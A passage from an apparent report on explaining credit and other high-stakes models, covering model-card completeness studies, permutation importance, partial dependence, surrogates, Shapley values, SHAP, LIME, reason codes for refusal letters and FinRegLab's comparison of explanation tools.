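Some of the missing information may exist in a form the tool could not read. The tool found no statement of intended use for any of the 97,940 models, which is hard to believe. Mamirov and colleagues examined 100 Hugging Face model cards and found 947 different section names, including 97 for usage information alone. Software that looks for one standard heading would miss most of these. Roughly 60% of the 100 cards mentioned out-of-scope uses, and about 65% mentioned safety evaluation, though often superficially. Over 90% covered the model's architecture and evaluation metrics.

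The two studies therefore differ on how much documentation is missing, but both find that developers document technical specifications more reliably than limits and risks. A case reviewer or compliance officer needs the limits and risks more.

Completeness scores also depend on how much weight the scorer gives each topic. Mamirov and colleagues' scheme gives 45 of 100 points to safety evaluations and critical risks such as cyberattacks, 4 to a description of the architecture, and 3 to fairness and bias evaluations. Intended use and model data together are worth 25, so a developer could leave out both and still score 75. A bank choosing a model should therefore look at the individual fields.

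Large developers do not disclose much more. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) gave 13 companies an average score of 40.69 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. The index changed its indicators and its set of companies between the two years, so the averages aren't directly comparable. But some companies did become less open. In 2024, AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power and energy it used for training, but in 2025 it did not. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its test data. Without that information, a validator cannot tell whether a high test score reflects ability or memorised answers.

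Even a published score can be hard to check. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) covers about 102,000 results from 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks (standard tests). Reports omitted at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test for 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric. Some 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs had results from only one party. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their results differed by more than the study's 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases. A validator who copies a developer's figure into a risk assessment may be relying on a number that another tester would not reproduce.

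Incentives partly explain the gaps. In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) graded 186 release reports from developers on a scale of 0 to 3 for detail on bias, unequal performance, privacy and four other impacts. The reports averaged 0.77, while evaluations by outsiders averaged 2.64. The comparison favours the outside evaluations, because the researchers found them by searching for work on these impacts, but the developers' low average is informative on its own. One developer told the researchers that such evaluations often run only if they support product adoption, affect business metrics "or if regulation forces us".

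Regulation has not ensured complete documentation in medicine. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* examined the public summaries of 168 devices authorised in 2024. Only 15.5% reported the race or ethnicity of the people in the data, and fewer than a fifth gave complete sensitivity and specificity figures, which measure how well a device detects disease and rules it out. A hospital needs to know which groups a device works for before it can restrict its use to them.

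The United States briefly had a more direct requirement. From January 2025, certified health-record software that offered a predictive tool had to show users 31 "source attributes". These included the tool's funding, intended population, training data, validation and known risks (Nonalgorithmic, *Who is exposed when the label comes off?*, 2026). The federal health IT office, ONC, has dropped this model-card requirement (Pennic, *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, 2026). Most of the new rule takes effect 60 days after its publication, scheduled for 28 October, and the rest on 1 January 2027 (ONC, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, 2026).

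ONC proposed removing the requirement because of a lack of demonstrated clinical utility, according to the law firm Reed Smith. The objection should be taken seriously, because completeness studies measure what developers wrote down, not whether reading it improved anyone's decisions. But the requirement had applied for only about a year, which left little time to show whether it was useful, and removing it makes that evidence harder to collect.

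### Permutation importance

A card that says a model "uses debt, missed payments and account age" gives no idea how much each one matters. Permutation importance is a common way to measure this. Breiman introduced it in 2001 for random forests, models that combine many decision trees, but it works with any model. The engineer measures the model's error on data with known outcomes, then shuffles one feature so that each applicant receives another applicant's value, and measures the error again:

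importance of a feature = error after shuffling − error before shuffling

Engineers usually average this over several shuffles. In the credit example, assume that 30% of applicants have high debt, 20% have two missed payments and 20% have a young account. Assume too that the features are unrelated and the scores match true default rates. Shuffling missed payments changes the value for 32% of applicants (2 × 0.2 × 0.8). Each change moves the score by 8 points for people with low debt and 12 for people with high debt. The mean squared error therefore rises by

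0.32 × (0.7 × 8² + 0.3 × 12²) = 28.2

The same calculation gives 10.8 for debt and 1.3 for account age. To run it on real data, the lender would need repayment outcomes for refused applicants, perhaps from another lender.

These numbers depend heavily on the measure of error. If the engineer instead counts changed decisions, shuffling missed payments changes the outcome for 9.6% of applicants, shuffling debt changes it for 8.4%, and shuffling account age changes it for none. Missed payments appear almost three times as important as debt by the first measure but only slightly more important by the second. A validator testing predicted default rates would want the first measure, while a compliance officer asking what drives refusals would want the second.

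Shuffling fails mainly when features are correlated. Suppose the lender adds a second measure of debt that always agrees with the first, and the retrained model gives each measure half of the original weight, so its scores do not change. Shuffling one measure now moves the score only half as far, so its squared effect falls to a quarter, or 2.7. The two effects add up to 5.4, half the original, although debt matters as much as before. A reviewer could wrongly conclude that debt had become a minor factor.

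Shuffling also creates applicants who could not exist, with high debt by one measure and low debt by the other. The training data contained no such applicants, so the model's scores for them may be arbitrary. *Unrestricted Permutation Forces Extrapolation* (Hooker, Mentch and Zhou, 2021) showed that this can distort the importance of correlated features. One remedy is to shuffle related features together, which measures the importance of debt as a whole. Another is to retrain the model without the feature, though this tests whether the lender could do without it rather than how much the current model uses it.

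### Partial dependence and accumulated local effects

Importance has no direction: a high value could mean that missed payments raise the score or lower it. Partial dependence shows the direction and size of an effect. The engineer sets a feature to the same value for every applicant, leaves their other features alone, and averages the model's outputs:

PD(v) = (1/n) × Σ f(v, other features of applicant i)

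Here n is the number of applicants and v is the chosen value. If no applicant had missed a payment, the average predicted risk would be 8 + 4 × 0.3 + 2 × 0.2 = 9.6. If every applicant had missed two, it would be 18.8, so a partial dependence plot would show a rise of 9.2 points.

No applicant has a rise of 9.2. Missed payments add 8 points for someone with low debt and 12 for someone with high debt, and 9.2 is the average when 30% have high debt. The plot does not show interactions like this, where the effect of one feature depends on another. The engineer can show them by drawing a separate line for each applicant, a method called individual conditional expectation. At the lender, the lines would form two groups, one rising by 8 and the other by 12. A validator would then see that the model treats the two groups differently and that someone should justify the extra 4 points.

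Partial dependence can also mislead when features are correlated, because it assigns two missed payments to everyone, including people whose other features make this very unlikely. The credit formula is defined for every combination, but a neural network can produce strange outputs where it had no training data, and these enter the average. Xin, Hooker and Huang (2024), in *Why You Should Not Trust Interpretations in Machine Learning*, showed how a dishonest developer could exploit this by altering a model's outputs mainly for unlikely combinations, so that its partial dependence plot looked neutral while the model still discriminated on real cases. An auditor should therefore not accept a flat plot as proof that a feature has no effect.

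Apley and Zhu developed accumulated local effects (ALE) to avoid most of these unrealistic cases. The engineer divides the feature's range into intervals. Within each interval, the calculation uses only the applicants who are already there, moves them from its lower edge to its upper edge, and averages the change in their scores. Adding up the averages gives the curve:

ALE(v) = Σ (average change within each interval up to v) − constant

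The constant centres the curve on zero.

A yes-or-no feature has only one interval, so ALE would give the same 9.2 as before. A difference can appear if the lender instead counts missed payments from 0 to 2. Suppose each missed payment adds 4 points, plus another 2 if debt is high. An applicant with no missed payments or two gets the same score as in the original model. Suppose also that 20% of applicants with at most one missed payment have high debt, compared with 70% of those with two. If a fifth of all applicants have two missed payments, 30% overall have high debt, as before.

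| Step | Partial dependence | ALE |
|---|---|---|
| From 0 to 1 missed payment | 4.6 | 4.4 |
| From 1 to 2 missed payments | 4.6 | 5.4 |
| Total | 9.2 | 9.8 |

Partial dependence applies the overall 30% to both steps. ALE uses the applicants near each step, so it shows that the second missed payment counts more heavily against those who actually have two. This result is closer to what the lender's customers experience.

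ALE still averages over people within each interval, so it also hides the difference between low and high debt. Because different applicants contribute to each step, the total of 9.8 is not the effect for any one person who goes from no missed payments to two. The result can also change with the number of intervals. For a model with strong interactions, a validator needs plots of feature pairs as well as single features.

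### Surrogate models

Engineers sometimes replace a complicated model, for the purpose of explanation, with a simple one that imitates it. They collect the original model's outputs and train a small decision tree or a weighted sum to predict those outputs, not the real repayments. The imitation is called a surrogate. A common measure of its fit is

R² = 1 − Σ(f − g)² / Σ(f − average f)²

where f is the original score and g is the surrogate's. An R² of 1 means a perfect match.

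With unrelated features and the percentages used for permutation importance, the best surrogate that gives each feature a single weight is

g = 7.76 + 4.8D + 9.2M + 2A

The surrogate's R² is about 0.97, and with a limit of 20 it reproduces the model's decision for all eight kinds of applicant. Most reviewers would consider that excellent, but the surrogate has no term for debt and missed payments together, so a validator who read only the surrogate would not learn that the model has one.

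The error could affect decisions if the lender changed its limit to 22. The model gives an applicant with high debt, missed payments and an older account a score of 24, so it would still refuse them. The surrogate gives the same applicant 21.8 and would predict an acceptance. A high average fit is therefore not enough, and the engineer should also report the largest errors and check the fit near the decision limit.

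Correlated features make a surrogate's reasons even less trustworthy, because different sets of weights can imitate the same model almost equally well. This problem is central to a well-known argument about COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending. In 2016, the news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple statistical model to COMPAS scores from Broward County, Florida, and reported that Black defendants were more likely to receive higher scores even after accounting for age and criminal history. Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, later objected that COMPAS seems to depend on age non-linearly, so a simple model that handled age badly could wrongly attribute part of age's effect to race. The objection shows that the surrogate could not settle how COMPAS used its inputs, but it doesn't show that COMPAS was fair.

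*Five policy uses of algorithmic transparency and explainability* (2023) notes that the CFPB warned lenders in Circular 2022-03 (since withdrawn) that explanations based on "approximate models" might not be accurate enough for refusal notices. Regulation B still requires accurate reasons, so a surrogate is safer for helping a validator look for patterns than for supplying the reasons in a refusal notice.

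### Error rates by subgroup

The methods so far describe what a model does with its features. Error rates by subgroup show who bears the cost when it is wrong. For a lender, two rates matter most:

false refusal rate = good payers refused / all good payers

false acceptance rate = defaulters accepted / all defaulters

An analyst calculates each rate separately for groups such as men and women or age bands. This does not require access to the model's internal calculation, so an outside auditor can do it for an opaque model. It can also detect a feature that stands in for a protected characteristic. For example, deleting an applicant's age from the data achieves little if the age of the account carries similar information.

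The lender cannot calculate either rate without repayment records for refused applicants, but it can compare predicted and actual defaults by group among the people it accepted. If accepted applicants under 25 had an average predicted risk of 14% but only 9% defaulted, the model would be overestimating their risk, which would be a reason to recalibrate it.

Another difficulty is that rates for small groups are imprecise. If 5 of 50 applicants in a group default, the rate is 10%, but a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 4% to 21%. A model card that reports only the 10% could lead a validator to act on noise or dismiss a real problem. The card should also give the number of people in the group and the interval.

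Correlated features make the cause of a gap hard to identify. The 2 points for a young account may be too many for applicants of every age. Applicants under 25 more often have young accounts, so the model would then overestimate their risk as a group. Comparing people of different ages whose accounts are equally old would help a validator check whether this explains the gap. In the United States, the necessary data can also be hard to collect because Regulation B generally prohibits lenders from asking about race outside mortgages and a few other cases. Analysts often estimate race from surnames and addresses instead, which introduces errors.

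Chouldechova (2017) proved in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact* that if two groups have different underlying rates of the outcome, an imperfect classifier whose positive predictions are equally reliable for both cannot also have equal false positive and false negative rates. A compliance officer therefore has to decide which kind of equality matters for the loan, and the card should record that choice.

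### The dispute over interpretable models

All of these methods leave something out, which Rudin considers a reason not to rely on them. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models* (Rudin, 2019) argues that a separate explanation of an opaque model must be wrong somewhere, because an explanation that matched the model perfectly would be the model, and nobody would need the original. An explanation that is right for 90% of cases is wrong for the other 10%, and the reader may not know which. An interpretable model avoids this problem because it doesn't need a separate explanation.

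Rudin also denies that interpretable models are usually less accurate when the features are meaningful, as they are in credit and criminal justice. Many models often fit a dataset almost equally well, and if there are enough of them, at least one is likely to be simple. Rudin cites a model of three short rules about age, sex and previous offences that predicted rearrest in the Broward County data about as accurately as COMPAS. COMPAS relies on a questionnaire with more than 130 items, so data entry mistakes are harder to notice.

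Similar evidence comes from credit. In 2018 the scoring company FICO and several partners held a competition to build an opaque model of default and then explain it. A team including Rudin submitted an interpretable model instead and, according to Rudin and Radin (2019) in *Why Are We Using Black Box Models in AI When We Don't Need To?*, lost hardly any accuracy.

Rudin's strictest proposal is that nobody should deploy an opaque model for certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable one performs equally well. A weaker version would require organisations to report how accurate the interpretable alternatives are. It is easier to defend because it requires a measurement without assuming the result.

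Larger comparisons on tabular data, such as rows of people and columns of features, mostly support Rudin's claim about accuracy. *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-Off* (Kruschel and colleagues, 2025) compared seven generalised additive models with seven common machine-learning models on 20 datasets. A generalised additive model gives each feature its own curve and adds up the results, so a reader can inspect every curve. After 68,500 training runs, the researchers found no strict trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. Some additive models also include terms for pairs of features. The invented credit model is one of these, so a reader can see the interaction that a partial dependence plot hides.

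Opaque methods, however, have improved. *Accurate Predictions on Small Data with a Tabular Foundation Model* (Hollmann et al., 2025) introduced TabPFN, a neural network trained in advance on millions of artificial datasets. It outperformed earlier methods by a wide margin on datasets of up to 10,000 rows. In classification, it took 2.8 seconds to beat a combination of the strongest earlier methods that had been tuned for four hours. A lender with few past loans might lose meaningful accuracy by refusing to use such a model.

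However, a lender cannot tell from an average over public benchmarks how much it would lose. It should train both kinds of model on its own data and compare them, including by subgroup. This comparison would still leave out refused applicants, so an opaque model that appears slightly better could be worse for people with high debt and missed payments, and no one could check this from its formula.

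Critics of Rudin's position also point out that simple models can mislead. Lipton's *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) argues that a linear model with very many features, or heavily processed ones, may be no easier to understand than a neural network. The linear model's weights can also change greatly depending on which other features the engineer includes. If the lender had two measures of debt, a simple model could give all the weight to either one, and a credit officer might conclude that the other was irrelevant.

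A readable model can also learn something false. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana et al., 2015) described models that predicted deaths from pneumonia and learned that asthma lowered the risk. Doctors had been sending patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the extra treatment kept more of them alive. A hospital that used the prediction to send such patients home would have endangered them.

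Rudin's opponents can use the case to show that someone can read a model correctly without understanding the causes behind it, but overall it seems to favour Rudin. The researchers could see the asthma term in the interpretable model and remove it, whereas a neural network trained on the same data could have learned the same pattern without anyone noticing. This advantage depends on the reader knowing enough medicine to find the term suspicious, and experiments with validators are needed to show how often that happens.

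Some institutions already lean towards simple models. The insurance guidance that Pérez-Cruz and colleagues summarise suggests considering simpler models when an AI system is high-risk or the tools for explaining it are limited. *Five policy uses of algorithmic transparency and explainability* reports that US credit rules may also encourage simpler models, because they make lenders cautious about opaque ones. An officer at one creditor said developers have to ask about each variable, "[a]re you comfortable telling the world that this is what you're relying on?"

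## Explaining one decision by its inputs: feature attribution and stated reasons

Even a lender with a readable formula has to decide how much of an applicant's score comes from each input. For the applicant who scores 26, the formula adds 4 points because high debt and missed payments occur together, so a feature attribution needs a rule for dividing those points between the two features. The most common rule comes from game theory, and a US lender can use it to choose the reasons in a refusal letter. The lender first has to decide whom to compare the applicant with, and that choice can change the main reason given for the refusal.

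### Shapley values

In the early 1950s the mathematician Lloyd Shapley worked out how to divide a team's winnings among players whose contributions depend on who else is playing. When his method is applied to a model, the features are the players, and the amount to divide is the difference between the applicant's score and the score of a reference case, called the baseline.

Suppose the baseline is a person with low debt, no missed payments and an older account, who scores 8. The engineer starts from this person and switches the features to the applicant's values one at a time. There are six possible orders:

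| Order | Debt adds | Missed payments add | Account age adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debt, missed payments, age | 4 | 12 | 2 |
| Debt, age, missed payments | 4 | 12 | 2 |
| Age, debt, missed payments | 4 | 12 | 2 |
| Missed payments, debt, age | 8 | 8 | 2 |
| Missed payments, age, debt | 8 | 8 | 2 |
| Age, missed payments, debt | 8 | 8 | 2 |
| Average | 6 | 10 | 2 |

Whichever of debt and missed payments comes second also brings in the extra 4 points. A feature's Shapley value is its average effect over all the orders, so missed payments get 10, debt gets 6 and account age gets 2. The general formula gives the same result without listing every order:

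φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

The sum covers every set S of features that leaves out feature i. Here n is the number of features, |S| is the number in the set, and v(S) is the score when the features in S have the applicant's values and the others keep the baseline's. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. For missed payments, the calculation is

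(1/3 × 8) + (1/6 × 12) + (1/6 × 8) + (1/3 × 12) = 10

where the four sets are no features, debt alone, account age alone, and both.

The three values add up to 18, the whole difference between 26 and 8. Researchers call this property completeness. Shapley proved that only this rule satisfies completeness and three other conditions: features with identical effects get equal values, a feature with no effect gets zero, and the values for the sum of two models are the sums of the values for each. The proof is a good reason to split the 4 points this way, but it doesn't determine which baseline to use.

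### How the baseline changes the main reason

The official commentary on Regulation B, in the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, does not require any one method of selecting reasons but describes two acceptable ones. Both select the factors on which the applicant's score fell furthest below an average. One takes the average over applicants who scored at or slightly above the minimum passing score, and the other takes it over all applicants.

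This wording suits a scorecard in which every factor earns its own points. The credit model does not quite fit because of the 4 shared points, but Shapley values can still give each factor a number. A higher score means higher risk, so the applicants who only just pass score 16 or 18. They all have two missed payments and low debt. If the baseline is one of these applicants with an older account and a score of 16, missed payments get 0 because the baseline has them too. Debt gets 8 because it now always adds the 4 shared points, and account age gets 2.

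For the average of all applicants, assume unrelated features and the same percentages as for permutation importance. The table compares the results.

| Baseline | Baseline score | Missed payments | Debt | Account age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean record | 8 | 10 | 6 | 2 |
| Average of all applicants | 11.4 | 8.5 | 4.5 | 1.6 |
| Just approved, with two missed payments | 16 | 0 | 8 | 2 |

The clean-record baseline ranks the features in the same order as the average of all applicants, though it is not one of the commentary's two reference groups. The just-approved baseline ranks debt first. The model and the applicant are the same in every row, so both rankings are correct. The first explains why this applicant is riskier than most, and the second why this applicant failed when others with a poor record passed.

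The commentary also accepts any method whose results are substantially similar to those of either method it describes, so a lender could give either "missed payments" or "amount of debt" as the leading reason. A letter that gave only the top two reasons under the just-approved baseline would be harder to defend. It would cite the debt and the new account but omit the missed payments, even though the applicant would have scored 14 without the missed payments and account age never affects a decision. The commentary says a lender may not leave out any factor that was a principal reason. The safest letter for this applicant cites both the debt and the missed payments, whichever baseline the lender uses.

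The baseline also matters to case reviewers. If the missed payments were recorded in error, a credit officer needs a reason to check them. A chart that shows 10 points for missed payments gives the officer that reason. A chart that uses just-approved applicants as its baseline shows 0, which the officer could easily take to mean that the payment record played no part in the refusal. Any attribution chart should therefore state its baseline.

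Blattner, Stark and colleagues (2023), in *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*, report that some lenders' methods compare every refused applicant with the same accepted applicant, while others use one with similar attributes or a whole group of approved borrowers.

### How SHAP estimates the values

The Shapley formula needs a score for every possible set of features, and a model with n features has 2ⁿ sets. The credit model has 8 sets, and a model with 20 features has just over a million. For a model with 652 features, the number of sets has 197 digits.

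SHAP, short for Shapley Additive Explanations, is a family of methods for estimating the values. Lundberg and Lee introduced it in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017). Their general-purpose version, Kernel SHAP, works with any model:

1. The software picks a sample of feature sets.
2. For each set, it gives the chosen features the applicant's values, fills in the others from baseline data, and records the model's score.
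3. It fits a weighted sum that predicts the score from which features were in the set.

Lundberg and Lee showed that the coefficients of this sum are the Shapley values if the sample includes every set and the sets are weighted in a particular way. Very small and very large sets get the most weight because they show most clearly the effect of one feature alone or of removing it. With a partial sample, the coefficients are estimates and can change between runs. Two features with nearly equal values might swap ranks, which could change the reasons given in a letter.

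Shapley values take less computation when the model is made of decision trees. A decision tree sends each applicant down a path of yes-or-no questions to an endpoint with a score. Each endpoint depends only on the features along its path, so all the sets that differ only in other features give the same result there. Lundberg and colleagues' method, Tree SHAP, counts these sets together as it moves down the tree, then adds the results for all the trees in the model, which the fourth of Shapley's conditions allows. The computation grows with the number of trees, the number of endpoints and the square of the depth, rather than with 2ⁿ. The values are exact, and a lender can compute them for every application.

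Even an exact SHAP value depends on how the software fills in missing features. Most models cannot run with a blank input, so SHAP usually substitutes values from a background dataset of other applicants and averages the resulting scores. It can draw these values regardless of the applicant's known features, or only from people who resemble the applicant on those features.

Suppose the lender's records also show whether applicants are under 25. The formula ignores this feature, but everyone under 25 has a young account and nobody else does. Account age contributed 1.6 points relative to the average applicant. If the software draws values independently, account age still gets 1.6 and the applicant's own age gets 0. If it draws from similar people, learning that someone is under 25 also reveals that their account is young, so each feature gets 0.8.

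*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) argues that the right choice depends on the purpose. In a refusal letter, attributing 0.8 points to the applicant's age would be a mistake, because the CFPB's commentary says the reasons may relate only to factors that the system actually scored. The same attribution would be a useful warning to an auditor checking whether account age stands in for the applicant's age.

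Like shuffling, filling in values independently creates impossible applicants that a dishonest developer can exploit. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020) built classifiers that discriminated on real cases but not on the artificial ones that explanation software generates. The resulting attributions could hide the role of race, so an auditor would also need to test the model on real cases.

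### LIME and integrated gradients

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), proposed by Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin in *"Why Should I Trust You?"* (2016), fits a small surrogate model around one case. It generates variations of the applicant, records the model's score for each, counts the variations closest to the applicant more heavily, and fits a simple weighted sum. The weights in that sum are the explanation.

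LIME's result depends on which cases count as close to the applicant. If all eight kinds of applicant count equally, LIME gives missed payments 10, debt 6 and account age 2, the same as the Shapley values against a clean record. If only the cases that differ from the applicant in one feature count, the values are 12, 8 and 2. LIME then measures the effect of changing each feature alone and counts the extra 4 points twice, so the values add up to 22, although there are only 18 points to explain. LIME also reports how well its surrogate fits the model nearby, and a reviewer should ask to see this.

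Integrated gradients is a method for neural networks, from *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017). It moves in a straight line from the baseline to the applicant and measures how steeply the score responds to each feature along the way:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − bᵢ) × ∫₀¹ (slope of f in feature i at b + α(x − b)) dα

Here x is the applicant, b is the baseline, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the applicant. If debt could take any value between 0 and 1, its slope in the credit formula would be 4 + 4M. Starting from a clean record, this slope rises steadily from 4 to 8, so debt gets the average, 6. Missed payments get 10 and account age gets 2. Like Shapley values, these values are complete. When there are many features, the calculation needs far fewer model runs than Kernel SHAP, but it requires a model with usable slopes, which ordinary decision trees do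 not have. It also depends on the baseline as much as Shapley values do.

### Turning attributions into reason codes

A refusal letter cannot list hundreds of attributions, so lenders convert them into reason codes, which are short standard phrases such as "length of employment". To do this, they group the features, rank the groups and choose the words, and each step can change what the applicant learns.

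Grouping related features can reverse the order of the reasons. Suppose the lender records each of the two missed payments as a separate feature. Against a clean record, each gets 5 points and debt still gets 6, so debt ranks first. If the lender adds the two payments together before ranking, missed payments rank first with 10. The grouped ranking is better, because the ungrouped one depends only on how the engineers arranged the data. Blattner and colleagues note that lenders already group related features for traditional models, either by correlation or by logic. They also ask how much information lenders lose when they compress 100, 1,000 or 10,000 features into four codes.

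A ranking of the reasons for refusal should include only the features that counted against the applicant. Some software ranks attributions by size, ignoring whether they are positive or negative. If a long employment history lowered someone's risk by 6 points and high debt raised it by 5, that software would list the employment history as the main reason for refusal.

A lender must also give reasons from the step at which the applicant failed, which may not involve the model. According to the CFPB's commentary, a lender that automatically refuses anyone with a past bankruptcy must name the bankruptcy. If an applicant passes the scoring stage and a credit officer then refuses them, the reasons must come from the officer's assessment. If the score is borderline and the officer refuses after a further review, the reasons must come from both the score and the review. A SHAP chart of the score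 would explain only part of the last case and none of the first two, so officers need to record their own reasons. Another law requires lenders to pass on the key factors behind an applicant's credit score, but doing so does not meet this duty.

The stated reason has to match the factor the lender used, so ticking the closest item on Regulation B's sample checklist is not enough. For example, a lender that considers only references from banks should write "insufficient bank references" rather than the checklist's "insufficient credit references". The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023), since withdrawn, applied this rule to more unusual data. If a model refused an applicant because of their profession, "insufficient projected income" would probably not be specific enough, even if the lender believed the profession predicted income.

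The circular made the same point about shopping data. In 2008 the Federal Trade Commission alleged that the credit card company CompuCredit had cut customers' credit limits for using their cards at certain businesses, such as pawn shops and nightclubs. Under the circular, a lender that did this would have had to tell the customer what kind of shop or purchase had counted against them, rather than just citing "purchasing history".

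### FinRegLab's tests on real credit data

Blattner and colleagues tested how well commercial tools find the features behind a refusal. They did the study for FinRegLab, a non-profit research centre in Washington, working with Stanford University. Seven companies took part: Arthur, Fiddler, H2O.ai, RelationalAI, SolasAI, Stratyfy and Zest AI. The researchers anonymised each company's results and added open-source versions of SHAP and LIME for comparison.

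The data came from one of the three main US credit agencies and covered people who applied for a credit card in 2011 and 2012. The researchers trained four models to predict serious default within two years. The two simpler models, a logistic regression (a traditional statistical model) and a small neural network, each used 44 features. The other two, a larger neural network and a set of decision trees built with the XGBoost software, used all 652 features. On a common measure of accuracy, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the logistic regression scored 0.820, the larger neural network 0.860 and XGBoost 0.871.

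The main task was to name four features behind each of 3,000 refusals, with refusal defined as a predicted default risk above 10%. Five companies and four open-source tools each produced a set of answers. Four of the nine ranked features by positive SHAP values, two ranked them by absolute SHAP values, and three used LIME.

Nobody knew the true reasons for each refusal, so the researchers designed two indirect tests of faithfulness, which they call fidelity. In the nearest-neighbour test, they found another applicant who closely matched the refused one on the four named features. If those features explained the refusal, the model should usually refuse the neighbour too. In the perturbation test, they changed the four features in the applicant's favour where possible and measured how far the predicted risk fell. They also ran both tests on four randomly chosen features, and the perturbation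 test on the features most closely correlated with the named ones.

The table gives average results for the two complex models.

| Result | SHAP, ranked by positive values | LIME | Random features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbours accepted (lower is better) | 4% | 28% | 33% |
| Change in predicted default risk | −4 percentage points | +1 percentage point | 0 |
| Refused applicants brought under the limit | 13% | 3% | 2% |

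The tools that ranked features by positive SHAP values beat random features in every comparison, and beat the closely correlated features. LIME was barely better than chance, and changing the features it picked often raised the predicted risk. SHAP did worse when features were ranked by absolute value. One tool that ranked this way had 24% of neighbours accepted, compared with 6% for the worst tool that used positive values. Open-source tools performed about as well as commercial ones, so the choice of method mattered more than the supplier.

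LIME did much better on the logistic regression. The share of neighbours accepted fell to 18%, and in the perturbation test, changing the features LIME picked lowered the predicted risk by 12 points on average, compared with 7 points for those with positive SHAP values. This makes sense because LIME uses a weighted sum to describe a model, and logistic regression is close to a weighted sum. A lender cannot assume that a tool it validated on an old scorecard will work on a more complex replacement.

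A weakness of the nearest-neighbour test is that it rewards features that mark out risky applicants generally, even if the model relies on something else correlated with them. The perturbation test is a better check of whether the model relies on the features, and the good SHAP tools also passed it. But even with the best tool, the test brought only 15% of refused applicants under the limit. With 652 features, four rarely account for enough of the score to reverse a decision, so a letter with four accurate reasons can still omit most of the explanation.

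The tools also often selected different features. On the complex models, two tools using positive SHAP values had an average of 1.8 of the four features in common for the same applicant, and two LIME tools had 0.3. For the logistic regression, the figures were 2.4 and 1.1. When Blattner and colleagues grouped the features into 14 categories, such as loan balance or severe delinquency, agreement between the SHAP tools on the complex models rose to 2.3 out of four. They conclude that much of the disagreement between good tools comes from choosing different measures of similar information, and that grouping can resolve it.

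That conclusion is plausible, but agreement would rise with fewer categories even if the tools chose at random. When the researchers sorted features into four loan types, LIME tools agreed on 3.6 of the four reasons for the logistic regression, compared with 3.2 for the SHAP tools that had done better on the nearest-neighbour test. Their correlation analysis is stronger evidence because it has a random benchmark. On the complex models, the features that two positive-value SHAP tools named in the same position had an average correlation of 45 on a scale of 0 to 100, compared with 17 for random pairs and 13 for LIME.

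The reasons also depended on the model. When SHAP was used to explain both XGBoost and the larger neural network, only 30% of the reasons matched, even though the models used the same data and were almost equally accurate. Two models can reach similar predictions by using the data differently, so the mismatch need not be a fault in SHAP. But it does mean that the reasons given to an applicant describe one lender's model and may not reveal much about what makes the applicant a credit risk.

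In a second task, companies had to find a realistic way for each applicant to win approval within a year. For the logistic regression, they suggested an average of 8 changes, which would have worked for 80% of applicants. The average rose to 62 changes for XGBoost, which would have worked for 36%, and to 137 for the larger neural network, which would have worked for 27%. Many of the changes were bigger than any the researchers had seen in a year of real data. For more than a third of applicants refused by the complex models, a company's suggestions included none of the four features it had given as reasons, so an applicant who treated those reasons as advice could work on the wrong things.

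The study did not test reason codes themselves. The credit agency required the researchers to hide some feature names, so they could not check how lenders would put the results into words. The models were also less refined than the ones lenders use. But the study shows that a lender can compare explanation tools without knowing the true reasons for each decision. FinRegLab's *Explainability & Fairness in Machine Learning for Credit Underwriting* (2023), an overview of the research, adds that no single tool did best on every regulatory task.

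### Why methods disagree

The problem extends beyond credit. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues compared six explanation methods, including LIME, Kernel SHAP and integrated gradients, on tabular, text and image data. The methods often disagreed about which features mattered most, how to rank them, and whether a feature raised or lowered the output. The researchers also found that data scientists lacked a principled way to settle such disagreements, and that many relied on rules of thumb, such as trusting the method they knew best.

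Some disagreements between methods do not need settling, because the methods measure different things. *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2022) showed that eight popular methods approximate the model with a simpler function, but over different sets of cases and with different measures of error. It also proved that no method can approximate the model best for every set of cases. In the credit model, for example, missed payments are worth 12 points in the LIME version that counts only the closest cases, 10 in the version that counts all cases equally, and 0 in a comparison with a just-approved applicant.

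A reviewer who receives two conflicting feature-attribution charts should first check whether they use the same baseline and the same way of filling in missing features. If they do, the software may have used too few samples, or one method may be a poor approximation. Changing the disputed feature and running the model again is more useful than averaging the charts, which would hide the cause of the conflict.

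### What attributions cannot show

More computing power can remove sampling error, but some limits would remain even if every value were exact. Consider another lender with a model that has no interaction:

g = 8 + 6D + 10M + 2A

Like the original, this model gives the applicant a score of 26 and, compared with a clean record, attributes 10 points to missed payments, 6 to debt and 2 to account age. If the applicant pays off the debt, the original model's score falls to 18 and the first lender accepts. The second model's score falls only to 20, so a lender with the same limit refuses. Because the two charts are identical, the applicant could not tell from either one whether paying off the debt would be enough.

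Attributions can even fail to show whether a small change in an input would raise or lower the score. Suppose two models score applicants only on their debt. The first adds 1 point for every €1,000. The second adds 2 points for every €1,000 up to €8,000, then subtracts 3 for every further €1,000. A debt of €10,000 adds 10 points in both models, so any complete method that compares the applicant with someone who has no debt will attribute 10 points to debt in both. But if the applicant repays €1,000, the first score falls by 1 and the second rises by 3.

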